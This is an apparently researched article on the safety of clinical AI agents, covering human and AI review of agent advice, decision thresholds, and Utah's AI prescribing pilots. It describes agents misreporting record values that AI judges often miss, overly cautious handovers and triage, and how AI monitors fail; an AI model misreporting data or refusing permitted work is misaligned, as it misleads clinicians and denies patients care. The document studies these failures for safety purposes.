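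Reports alone can't provide a rate of harm because they don't include the number of patients for whom the tool worked. Ten reports about one product and two about another may only mean that more hospitals use the first. Joyce and colleagues point to a registry run by the American College of Radiology as a partial answer. It automatically collects results from certain AI tools at many hospitals, so it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report and can show a trend sooner than one hospital's data.

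### Why a model update restarts the clock

All of these methods depend on the tool staying the same while the evidence accumulates. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, so a hospital that buys the program now may receive a version that no trial has tested.

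Suppose the developer of the tool in the opening example releases a new version every three months. Hospitals would use each version on about 45,000 patients and replace it before any of them had completed six months, so no version would have complete outcomes while it was in use. The trial's 630,000 patients would be spread over 14 versions, and its average result might not be accurate for any single version.

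An agent's advice can change even if its underlying model does not, because a hospital may edit the agent's instructions, connect a new record search or update the guidelines it retrieves. The New Jersey researchers are evaluating a next phase to find patients whose scores are rising quickly, and the results for the original alerts may not apply to it.

Before release, developers can compare a new version's advice on stored cases with the old version's. If the advice is the same in nearly every case, most of the earlier evidence probably still applies, and reviewers can concentrate on the cases where it differs. The comparison is much less reliable for rare diseases, because the stored cases may not include any.

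Comparing each version only with the one before it also allows small losses to add up. If each version may miss up to 20% more cancers than the last, the margin used in the Swedish trial, after four updates the tool could miss about twice as many as the original (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Comparing every version with a fixed standard, such as the results of the version tested in the trial, prevents this.

Freezing a tool throughout a trial would keep the evidence valid, but it would also leave known errors in place and deny patients improvements. Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals require vendors to highlight changes that may affect safety, and that such changes may call for a new review. A hospital could accept a corrected drug warning at once but introduce a new underlying model one site at a time, using the sites still running the old version as controls.

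## Whether clinicians catch an agent's errors

Hospitals rely on clinicians to stop an agent's mistakes before they do harm, because outcomes that appear months later are too late to help the current patient. The clinician has to notice when the agent recommends something wrong or leaves out something the patient needs, and overrule it before anyone acts on its advice. A doctor who audits the agent's orders a week later may protect future patients, but not a patient who has already taken a wrongly recommended drug.

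Suppose an agent errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors. Then 2% of patients (0.05 × 0.40) still receive the wrong care. The reviewer will also overrule some correct advice. If that happens in 2% of the cases the agent got right, another 1.9% of patients (0.95 × 0.02) receive the wrong care. Review then lowers the error rate only from 5% to 3.9%.

### The errors a reviewer has to find

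The NOHARM test shows what kinds of error a reviewer would face. Wu and colleagues chose 100 cases from 4,356 electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, with ten cases for each of ten specialties. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as adding an item to the patient's medical history. This produced 1,000 variants.

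The researchers then had eight language models propose actions a doctor might take in each case, and condensed the proposals to 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A plan that leaves out an action rated 7 or higher contains an error of omission, and one that includes an action rated 3 or lower contains an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

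Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, because those cases included at least one action that all three physicians thought dangerous to leave out. Every model did worse on the variants, although the right advice was the same.

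Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor reviewing the agent's advice can question a drug on the screen but has to think of a missing test unprompted. Suppose the agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 40 of them omissions, and the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong recommendations but only 30% of the omissions. The reviewer then catches 21 errors (9 wrong recommendations and 12 omissions), and the other 29 reach patients.

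These rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly, not how many patients an AI injures. The cases are puzzling but mostly not urgent, and specialists at academic hospitals did most of the rating. The automated grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. But the list of actions came from language models, so the test may miss an omission that all eight models shared.

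### Doctors who ignored good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 US physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they could chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The researchers varied the order.

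The score combined precision (*P*), the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, with recall (*R*), the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 8 and 24. Omissions also lower the score, so a plan with no wrong recommendations that covers only half of the weighted actions scores 0.67.

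Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. In cases where they used the chat, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and they left out many of the AI's appropriate suggestions. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians' plans and the AI's suggestions therefore each included things the other lacked.

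The physicians wrote about cases on a screen, for a grader that rewards thoroughness. A busy doctor may leave routine counselling out of a written answer but still give it to a patient, although the researchers told both doctors and models to be comprehensive. The study is also better evidence of how often doctors ignore good advice than of how often they accept bad advice, because the researchers did not plant any errors in GPT-5.4's advice.

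### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Researchers in Kenya have studied both kinds of mistake with real patients. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. From early 2024, officers could press a button to send a patient's de-identified notes to GPT-4o and get advice during the visit.

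Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024. The harmful advice mentioned earlier appeared in 115 of the visits (7.8%), and the reviewers considered it a major safety concern in 37 of them. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug. The officer's final notes reflected the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in 42, a total of 58%. (Sivanathan and colleagues give 59% because they added two rounded percentages.) None of these 67 patients is known to have been injured, but the true injury rate could still be about 4%.

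The 58% probably overstates how often the AI misled officers. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the visits with major concerns and found that many were judgement calls and most involved omissions. In some, the AI endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes instead of correcting it, so the final notes would match the harmful advice even if the officer had ignored it.

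The officers more often ignored advice that would have helped. Their own first notes contained a safety problem in 547 of the 1,469 visits (37%), and the AI's advice led them to reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%). In 362 visits, the officer continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. Interviews with staff suggest this was partly because advice that didn't suit the clinic, such as a drug it did not stock, made officers trust the system less.

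### The Kenyan trial

An earlier quality-improvement study by Penda Health and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits. It found that clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The trial that followed measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

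Adjustment reversed the direction of the result, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the AI. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another had 24 without and 329 with. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients.

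The trial found no sign that the AI caused serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. But the researchers caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Detecting a modest difference in events this uncommon could require more than 100,000 patients.

The trial also tested review more directly by having an expert panel examine 1,000 of the red alerts that the system showed when it judged something in the notes wrong or harmful. The panel considered 918 of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and only 42 unsafe to any degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Only 82 alerts were neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned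 safe advice. The usual fault was therefore probably a failure to follow good advice.

### When reviewers cannot tell good advice from bad

A study in Nigeria shows how AI can improve clinicians' notes with little benefit to patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both of the worker's plans in random order, without labels showing which one the AI had influenced.

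After the feedback, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that the AI had improved care for 95%. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was less than one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer needed drugs but included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

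The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that helped.

This is a problem because, as the discussion of limited autonomy showed, review raises accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. A reviewer who rejects advice at random rejects the same share of good and bad advice. Such review lowers the accuracy of any reasonably accurate AI and can help only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

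Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, is therefore only part of the problem. The Nigerian workers rejected most of the AI's advice. Warning them to be more sceptical would have led them to reject more of the helpful advice as well as more of the harmful advice. They needed help telling the two apart, such as more training or a reason for each recommendation that they could check against the patient.

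Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians, who had not met the patients, to rate the plans for 59 of them. In the academics' ratings, the share of plans with errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. In the ratings of the physicians who had treated those patients, the difference was under 4 points, again compatible with no difference. The academics may have understood long-term risks better, since much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. But the treating physicians knew things that nobody had written down. Judging AI advice from notes alone, as in NOHARM and the Kenyan review of 1,469 visits, may therefore make the advice look more useful than it is.

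The workers had three-year diplomas and were seeing patients beyond their usual scope. They would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. A cardiologist who reviews advice about heart disease should do better than chance, but the result suggests that clinicians may miss errors when they use AI outside their own field, as many OpenEvidence users do.

None of these studies isolates automation bias. The American and Kenyan trials randomized access to the AI, not whether its advice was right. To measure the bias, researchers would have to give wrong advice to a random half of the clinicians and no advice to the rest, then compare how often each group makes the mistake contained in that advice.

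### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also get worse at catching errors as they use an agent. If the catch rate in the opening example falls from 60% to 40%, the share of patients harmed by the agent's errors rises from 2% to 3%. This decline can go unnoticed if the agent is more accurate, because an agent that errs in only 3% of cases leaves uncaught errors in 2% even when the reviewer catches just a third of them.

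The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study of four Polish centers by Budzyń and colleagues, which the Kenyan trial's researchers cite. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months, such as in workload or the mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

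A randomized study could test whether working with AI erodes doctors' skills by assigning some doctors to use it for a year and then testing everyone without it. The Kenyan trial had suitable comparison groups, but it lasted 12 weeks and measured patients' outcomes and the quality of care, not how well officers worked without AI. Its researchers call for work on designs that build clinicians' skills instead of eroding them.

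### AI that reviews AI

Because human reviewers tire and forget, some researchers use a second AI as the reviewer. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on NOHARM: one model revising its own answer, several models revising an answer in turn, and several models answering independently before another combined their answers. Teams of models did not always beat the best single model. The strongest model had to go last, and a weak final reviewer could make a good answer worse. Reviewing another model's answer improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

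In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) tested "councils" of four models on 100 written eye cases. All four models answered independently and then ranked the anonymous answers, and one model, as chair, wrote the final answer.

| Type of model | Harmful answers, single models | Harmful answers, council | Correct diagnosis, single models | Correct diagnosis, council |
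|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial | 22.5% | 10.0% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Fast commercial | 31.8% | 16.0% | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| Open | 38.5% | 22.0% | 83.2% | 91.0% |

The councils roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, but they were better at removing bad advice than at adding what was missing. Across all the cases, the share of answers that were harmful only because they left something out fell from about 14% to 10%, while the share whose harm involved a wrong recommendation fell from about 17% to 6%. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council tends to keep what its members' answers have in common and drop the rest, including a useful point that appeared in only one of them.

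The table compares each council with the average of its members, which is easier to beat than the best member. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers in 9% of cases, compared with 16% for the council it belonged to, so a hospital with access to GPT-5.2 would have done better without that council. An AI judge graded the answers. A second judge also found that the councils did better than their members' average, but the two judges agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful.

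### Planting errors to test the reviewer

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether an AI can review what an agent does in a patient's record, whereas the eye cases tested advice. The November study started with 193 correct runs in a simulated record system. From these, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six openly available models then judged the faulty and correct runs separately.

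A judge that calls everything unsafe catches every error, so Ghafouri measured

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the runs apart scores 0.

The judges' performance depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, Δ was about 0, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Many planted errors left the final answer unchanged, so the judges could not detect them. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the record's responses, they flagged only 7% of correct runs and caught most of the errors. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the record. Doctors who read an agent's fluent explanation instead of the laboratory result may also miss such errors, though Ghafouri tested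 only models.

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. The judges found only 49% of them on average, even with access to the full run. In nine of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri checked, the judge identified that the value contradicted the record but still rated the run safe. Medical training did not guarantee better judging. MedGemma, a model that Google adapted for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

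Using all six judges together raised Δ only slightly, from 0.81 for the best one to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. Adding a simple program that checked fixed rules, such as whether the agent had looked up the laboratory result before ordering the drug, helped more. The program caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The program found every skipped check but was weak at spotting wrong codes and units, which the judges nearly always caught.

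The judges also caught 95% of the skipped laboratory checks, but these were short tasks with a known required step, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that reviewers overlook omissions. Ghafouri cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which AI judges were close to chance at noticing what was missing. An open-ended consultation has no list of required steps to check the answer against.

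If 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, the best judge would raise three false alarms for every real one, and clinicians may stop reading its warnings. The judges were fairly small models, so stronger ones may do better, but no judge can find information missing from the record. If the chest-pain agent's search fails to return the cardiologist's letter, an AI reviewer that sees only the results of that search will approve the blood thinner too.

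### Who should have the last word

These findings weaken the main practical argument for *clinician decides*, that a human who signs every order will catch enough of the mistakes. A signature establishes who made the decision, and may establish who is legally responsible for it, but it doesn't show that anyone found the errors. The case for keeping a clinician is stronger when the clinician contributes something of their own. The American physicians thought of actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, and the Nigerian physicians knew things about their patients that weren't in the notes. A doctor who examines the patient and asks what the agent has left out is more useful than one who only reads and approves its recommendations.

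The Kenyan records lend some support to the case for *limited autonomy*. If the officers had followed all of the AI's advice, they would have acted on harmful advice in 48 more visits, but could have corrected a risky plan in as many as 362 more.

However, the count gives minor and fatal problems equal weight, and the reviewers used notes to judge the advice. More importantly, the AI in Kenya was responding to a clinical officer who had already questioned and examined the patient. An agent acting alone would have to gather that information itself, and the Kenyan studies did not test whether it could. Poor human review also doesn't make an agent safe. In Nigeria, the advice on tests and drugs was wrong about as often as it was right, so removing the human would not have helped.

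A hospital could measure how well its own doctors catch errors by planting known errors among the draft orders they review, as Ghafouri did with the AI judges. It would cancel any planted order that a doctor approved, so that none reached a patient. About 90 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points, and the doctors' handling of ordinary orders would show how often they overrule good advice. The hospital would then know how much protection it would lose by loosening review for a given task.

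## Deciding when a mistake cannot be undone

Some errors will get past any reviewer, so an agent's permission to act should also depend on whether anyone can repair the damage. Renewing the wrong allergy tablet may cause a week of sneezing, but giving a blood thinner to a patient with a torn aorta may kill them before anyone checks the agent's work. Decision theory can help a hospital work out how sure an agent should be before each kind of action, and when the agent should wait for more information.

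### How sure is sure enough

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treatment to someone who has it, and *H* the harm to someone who doesn't. Treatment gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*H*, so a doctor should treat when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

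*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 80 and *H* is 20, the threshold is 20 / 100 = 20%. A doctor should then treat a patient who has a 30% chance of the disease, even though the patient probably doesn't have it, because leaving a sick patient untreated does four times as much harm as treating a well one. If the treatment is more dangerous and *H* is 100, the threshold rises to 56%. An agent that uses the same confidence threshold for every action will therefore recommend safe treatments too rarely and dangerous ones too often.

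Someone has to choose values for *B* and *H*, and patients weigh the same harms differently. A patient who works as a surgeon may fear a drug that causes trembling hands more than a retired patient would. The formula also assumes that the doctor must decide now, with no chance to learn more.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. They showed that when better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

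Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of a disease, *B* is 80 and *H* is 100. The probability is above the 56% threshold, so treating now is better than never treating, but only slightly:

0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 = 8

Now suppose a decisive test is available, and that waiting for the result costs a sick patient 10 units of benefit. The doctor treats only patients who have the disease, so the average value is

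0.6 × (80 − 10) = 42

Waiting is much better because it spares the well patients the harm. But if a sick patient loses 70 units from the delay, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the doctor should treat at once. In general, when treating now is better than never treating, waiting is better still if a sick patient loses less than *H*(1 − *p*)/*p* from the delay, which is about 67 here.

Even if the test misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of well ones, waiting is worth about 34 with the shorter delay (0.6 × 0.9 × 70 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 100).

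Sometimes a doctor can start treatment and stop it if the test is negative. If a short course does a well patient only 5 units of harm, this option is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 5 = 46, more than either waiting or committing to the full treatment. For giant cell arteritis, doctors start steroids immediately and take a sample of the artery over the following days, because an untreated patient can lose their sight within days and a short course of steroids does little lasting harm.

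An agent can still misjudge the value of information if it considers one test at a time. Suppose a disease has a 10% probability, the treatment threshold is 50%, and each of two independent tests multiplies the odds by four when positive. One positive result raises the probability to only 31%, which doesn't change the decision, so each test looks worthless by itself. Two positive results raise it to 64%, which is above the threshold. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a proof that a system that always picks the single most informative question can do worse than one that plans several questions ahead.

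### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

The argument for waiting can lead an agent to treat inaction as safe when it isn't. In Sivanathan and colleagues' example, the woman with the sudden headache went to routine follow-up. If she has a burst aneurysm, it can bleed again within hours, and a second bleed is often fatal. An immediate brain scan would keep more of her options open than waiting would.

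The threshold formula gives the same answer. If finding the bleed has a benefit of 500 units and an unnecessary scan has a harm of 1, the threshold for scanning is 1 / 501, or about 0.2%. An agent might be 98% sure that she has a migraine or tension headache, but if bleeding around the brain accounts for even a quarter of the remaining 2%, her risk is 0.5% and she needs the scan. Sivanathan and colleagues therefore argue that triage should depend on confidence that the dangerous diagnoses have been excluded, rather than confidence in the most likely one.

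False information can push the estimated probability of a dangerous diagnosis below the threshold for action. Research has found that models accepted invented clinical details, such as a made-up laboratory value, and built on them in 50% to 82% of cases. Before an agent rules out a fatal disease because of one reassuring entry, it should check the source. For example, if a note says last week's scan was normal, the agent should open the scan report.

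### Why averages hide rare catastrophes

Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies. Under policy A, 100 of every 1,000 patients suffer a mild harm rated at 10 units, for an average of 1.0 per patient. Under policy B, one of every 1,000 patients suffers a catastrophe rated at 900 units, for an average of 0.9. Policy B's average is lower, so it causes less harm if 900 is the right value for the catastrophe.

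A developer is unlikely to know that average. A test on 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no catastrophe, in which case policy B looks harmless. A score that counts all errors equally makes the problem worse, because policy B makes one error for every 100 under policy A.

A model's worst result can be far below its average. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 690 difficult medical scenarios, some with missing or contradictory details, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 and never scored below 0.53.

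The lowest score is a poor way to rank models, though. It depends on a single answer, which may be a fluke, and it can only fall as testers add scenarios. GPT-5, one of the models under test, also did the initial grading. When clinicians checked about a tenth of the answers, they found that it had overrated some whose sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. A very low score is more useful as a reason to read the answer and find out what went wrong.

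One way to build concern for rare catastrophes into the agent's objective is to cap the probability of severe harm. The agent then chooses the policy with the best average result among those below a limit such as 1 in 10,000, which would rule out Policy B. The cap must count harm from failing to treat, or an agent could satisfy it by never treating anyone. The cap is also hard to verify, because the zero-failure calculation requires about 30,000 cases without severe harm to show that the limit holds.

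Another option is to average only the worst outcomes, a measure that financial analysts call conditional value at risk. In the worst 1% of cases, the average harm is 10 units under policy A and 90 under policy B (900 units averaged over ten patients), so policy A now looks better. The result depends on how many of the worst outcomes the developer includes. If policy B's catastrophe affected 1 patient in 100,000 instead, the average over the worst 1% would be only 0.9 and policy B would look better. Judging policies only by their worst possible outcome would rule out nearly every drug, because almost any drug can cause a fatal allergic reaction.

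### Avoiding states from which patients do not recover

An agent that treats a patient over several days can also learn which situations to avoid. In 2021 Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues published a method for finding medical dead-ends, which they defined as states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. They trained one model to estimate the risk of death and another to estimate the chance of recovery, and treated a state as a likely dead-end when both pointed the same way. If a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability λ, their rule limits how often a policy may choose it:

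π(*a*|*s*) ≤ 1 − λ

The rule forbids any treatment that always leads to a dead-end. It is looser for smaller risks. If a treatment has a 10% chance of leading to a dead-end, a policy may still choose it up to 90% of the time. The rule is useful because developers only need to know which treatments to avoid, not which one is best, and old records may contain enough data for that. Fatemi and colleagues found apparent dead-ends in the records of intensive care patients with sepsis.

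In 2023 Taylor Killian, Sonali Parbhoo and Marzyeh Ghassemi extended the method to estimate the full range of possible outcomes and focus on the worst ones. Their version gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average than the original, and hospitals can adjust how cautious it is.

Both methods learn from records, so a state may look like a dead-end only because doctors withdrew care from the patients in it. This may have happened with the sepsis records described earlier. Such an error matters more if the agent tells doctors that a patient is beyond help than if it only warns them against a drug.

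### Permissions that depend on the harm

A hospital can apply these ideas without a new model by sorting the agent's actions according to what happens if they are wrong.

| Action | If it was wrong | Reasonable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Search the record or draft a note | Staff delete the note | Act alone |
| Order a routine blood test | A needle prick, a bill and perhaps more tests | Act alone, within limits |
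| Start a mild skin cream | Irritation fades once the patient stops | Act alone, with later review |
| Start a blood thinner | Stopping the drug does not undo a bleed | A clinician confirms |
| Close a case or send a patient home | Treatment may come too late | A clinician confirms, unless the agent has excluded the dangerous diagnoses |

The last row is easy to forget because closing a case doesn't look like an action. For the chest-pain patient, the table would allow the agent to request the blood tests but not to order the blood thinner. It should also require the agent to request a scan of the aorta, since a tear is dangerous and nothing in the record rules it out.

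*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that would enforce such a table. Permission gates block a tool until the agent meets a condition, the system asks for human confirmation when confidence drops, and rollback functions undo completed steps. In medicine, rollback works only until the step reaches the patient. Software can cancel an order that a pharmacy hasn't filled, but it can't remove a swallowed dose. A hospital can allow more time for rollback by holding non-urgent orders for an hour before sending them.

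According to Sivanathan and colleagues, this caution can crowd emergency departments, lead to chains of further tests and cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings because so many are false. Suppose 10,000 people consult an agent about headaches, 20 of them have bleeding around the brain, and the agent sends 3,000 for scans and catches 19 of the 20. With the values used above, the benefit is 19 × 500 = 9,500 units, and the unnecessary scans do about 3,000 units of harm. But the formula includes only harm to the patients who are scanned. If 3,000 extra visits delay care for everyone else in the emergency department, and those delays do more than about 6,500 units of harm, the cautious agent does more harm than good.

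Clinicians who already miss many errors will miss more if an agent constantly asks them to confirm its actions. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and only ten are hard to undo, the hospital should require confirmation only for those ten. Waiting for confirmation can also cause irreversible harm. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, each minute without treatment destroys more tissue, so an order that sits in a doctor's queue for an hour does permanent damage. In such emergencies, the agent should page the team on duty instead of waiting for a reply.

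### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing rules of this kind on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state regulation for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo, and it asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

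The pilot with Nolla Health follows that principle closely. Nolla's agent diagnoses mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribes from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The system blocks or hands over patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, are under 18 or have severe acne. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can stop using it. Permanent harm is still possible, for example if the agent mistakes a skin cancer for a pimple or weak treatment allows scars to form.

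*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter terms, under which two physicians must approve each early prescription. Review loosens only after they have agreed with the agent at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the agent has stopped every time the rules required it. Physicians then check at least 10% of cases each month, and a severe injury returns the pilot to full review.

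### Utah's renewal pilot

The state's agreement with another company, Doctronic, covers far riskier drugs. Its agent renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle, and the agent checks a national database of filled prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs. Physicians would review renewals before the pharmacy received them for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

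The list ranged from vitamins to blood thinners and included flecainide, one of the two drugs that killed patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Outside doctors and pharmacists had checked the list before the launch and removed several other drugs. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later objected to some of the remaining drugs. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, and the state has since done so.

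The memorandum also proposed safeguards for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, three drugs that prevent clots. Before each renewal, the agent would ask about unusual bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would see a physician at about day 90. This is sensible because renewing the drug wrongly and letting it run out can both do permanent harm. A wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed, and a patient who runs out can have a stroke. A 30-day supply keeps the patient on the drug while limiting how long an error can last.

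The state argues that it must count the harm of missed medication, which by one estimate contributes to 125,000 US deaths a year. AI renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a category that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

A string of small, reversible steps can also add up to permanent harm. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. For example, one more month of the steroid prednisone does little damage, but years of it can weaken the bones. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That addresses the risk of the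 agent acting alone now, but not what could happen once review loosens. The May proposals go further and would require anyone on long-term prednisone to see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.

The agent also works with limited information, because a database of filled prescriptions doesn't show worsening kidney test results, a new pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still decided against requiring access to patients' full records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit. The office reasoned that the list already left out drugs that need routine blood tests. Yet the same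 memorandum proposes requiring blood tests for patients on some drugs that were on the list, namely the clot-preventing drugs and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two agreed with the agent 97% of the time.

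The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor because only the disagreements went to a second physician. A second review of the approvals might have found some that the first physician should have questioned. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Even so, in about 2 of every 100 requests (3% of 72%), the agent would have renewed a drug when two physicians wanted more information.

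The agent passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of these handovers too cautious. The state's review, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can tune the agent to approve more. By the threshold formula, approving more is reasonable for allergy tablets, but for blood thinners, avoiding one bleed is worth a few unnecessary handovers.

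About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the agent about as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

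### Which harms a few hundred patients can reveal

Measuring how often the agent agrees with physicians doesn't establish whether patients are safe. The rarer a harm is, the less likely it is to occur during a pilot.

| Patients | Harm affects 1 in 100 | Harm affects 1 in 1,000 | Harm affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
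| 1,250 | almost 100% | 71% | 12% |

Nolla's first 500 patients should therefore reveal common problems, such as irritated skin or frequent prescribing to people it should turn away, but probably not a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because most of the harms the pilot would miss are reversible.

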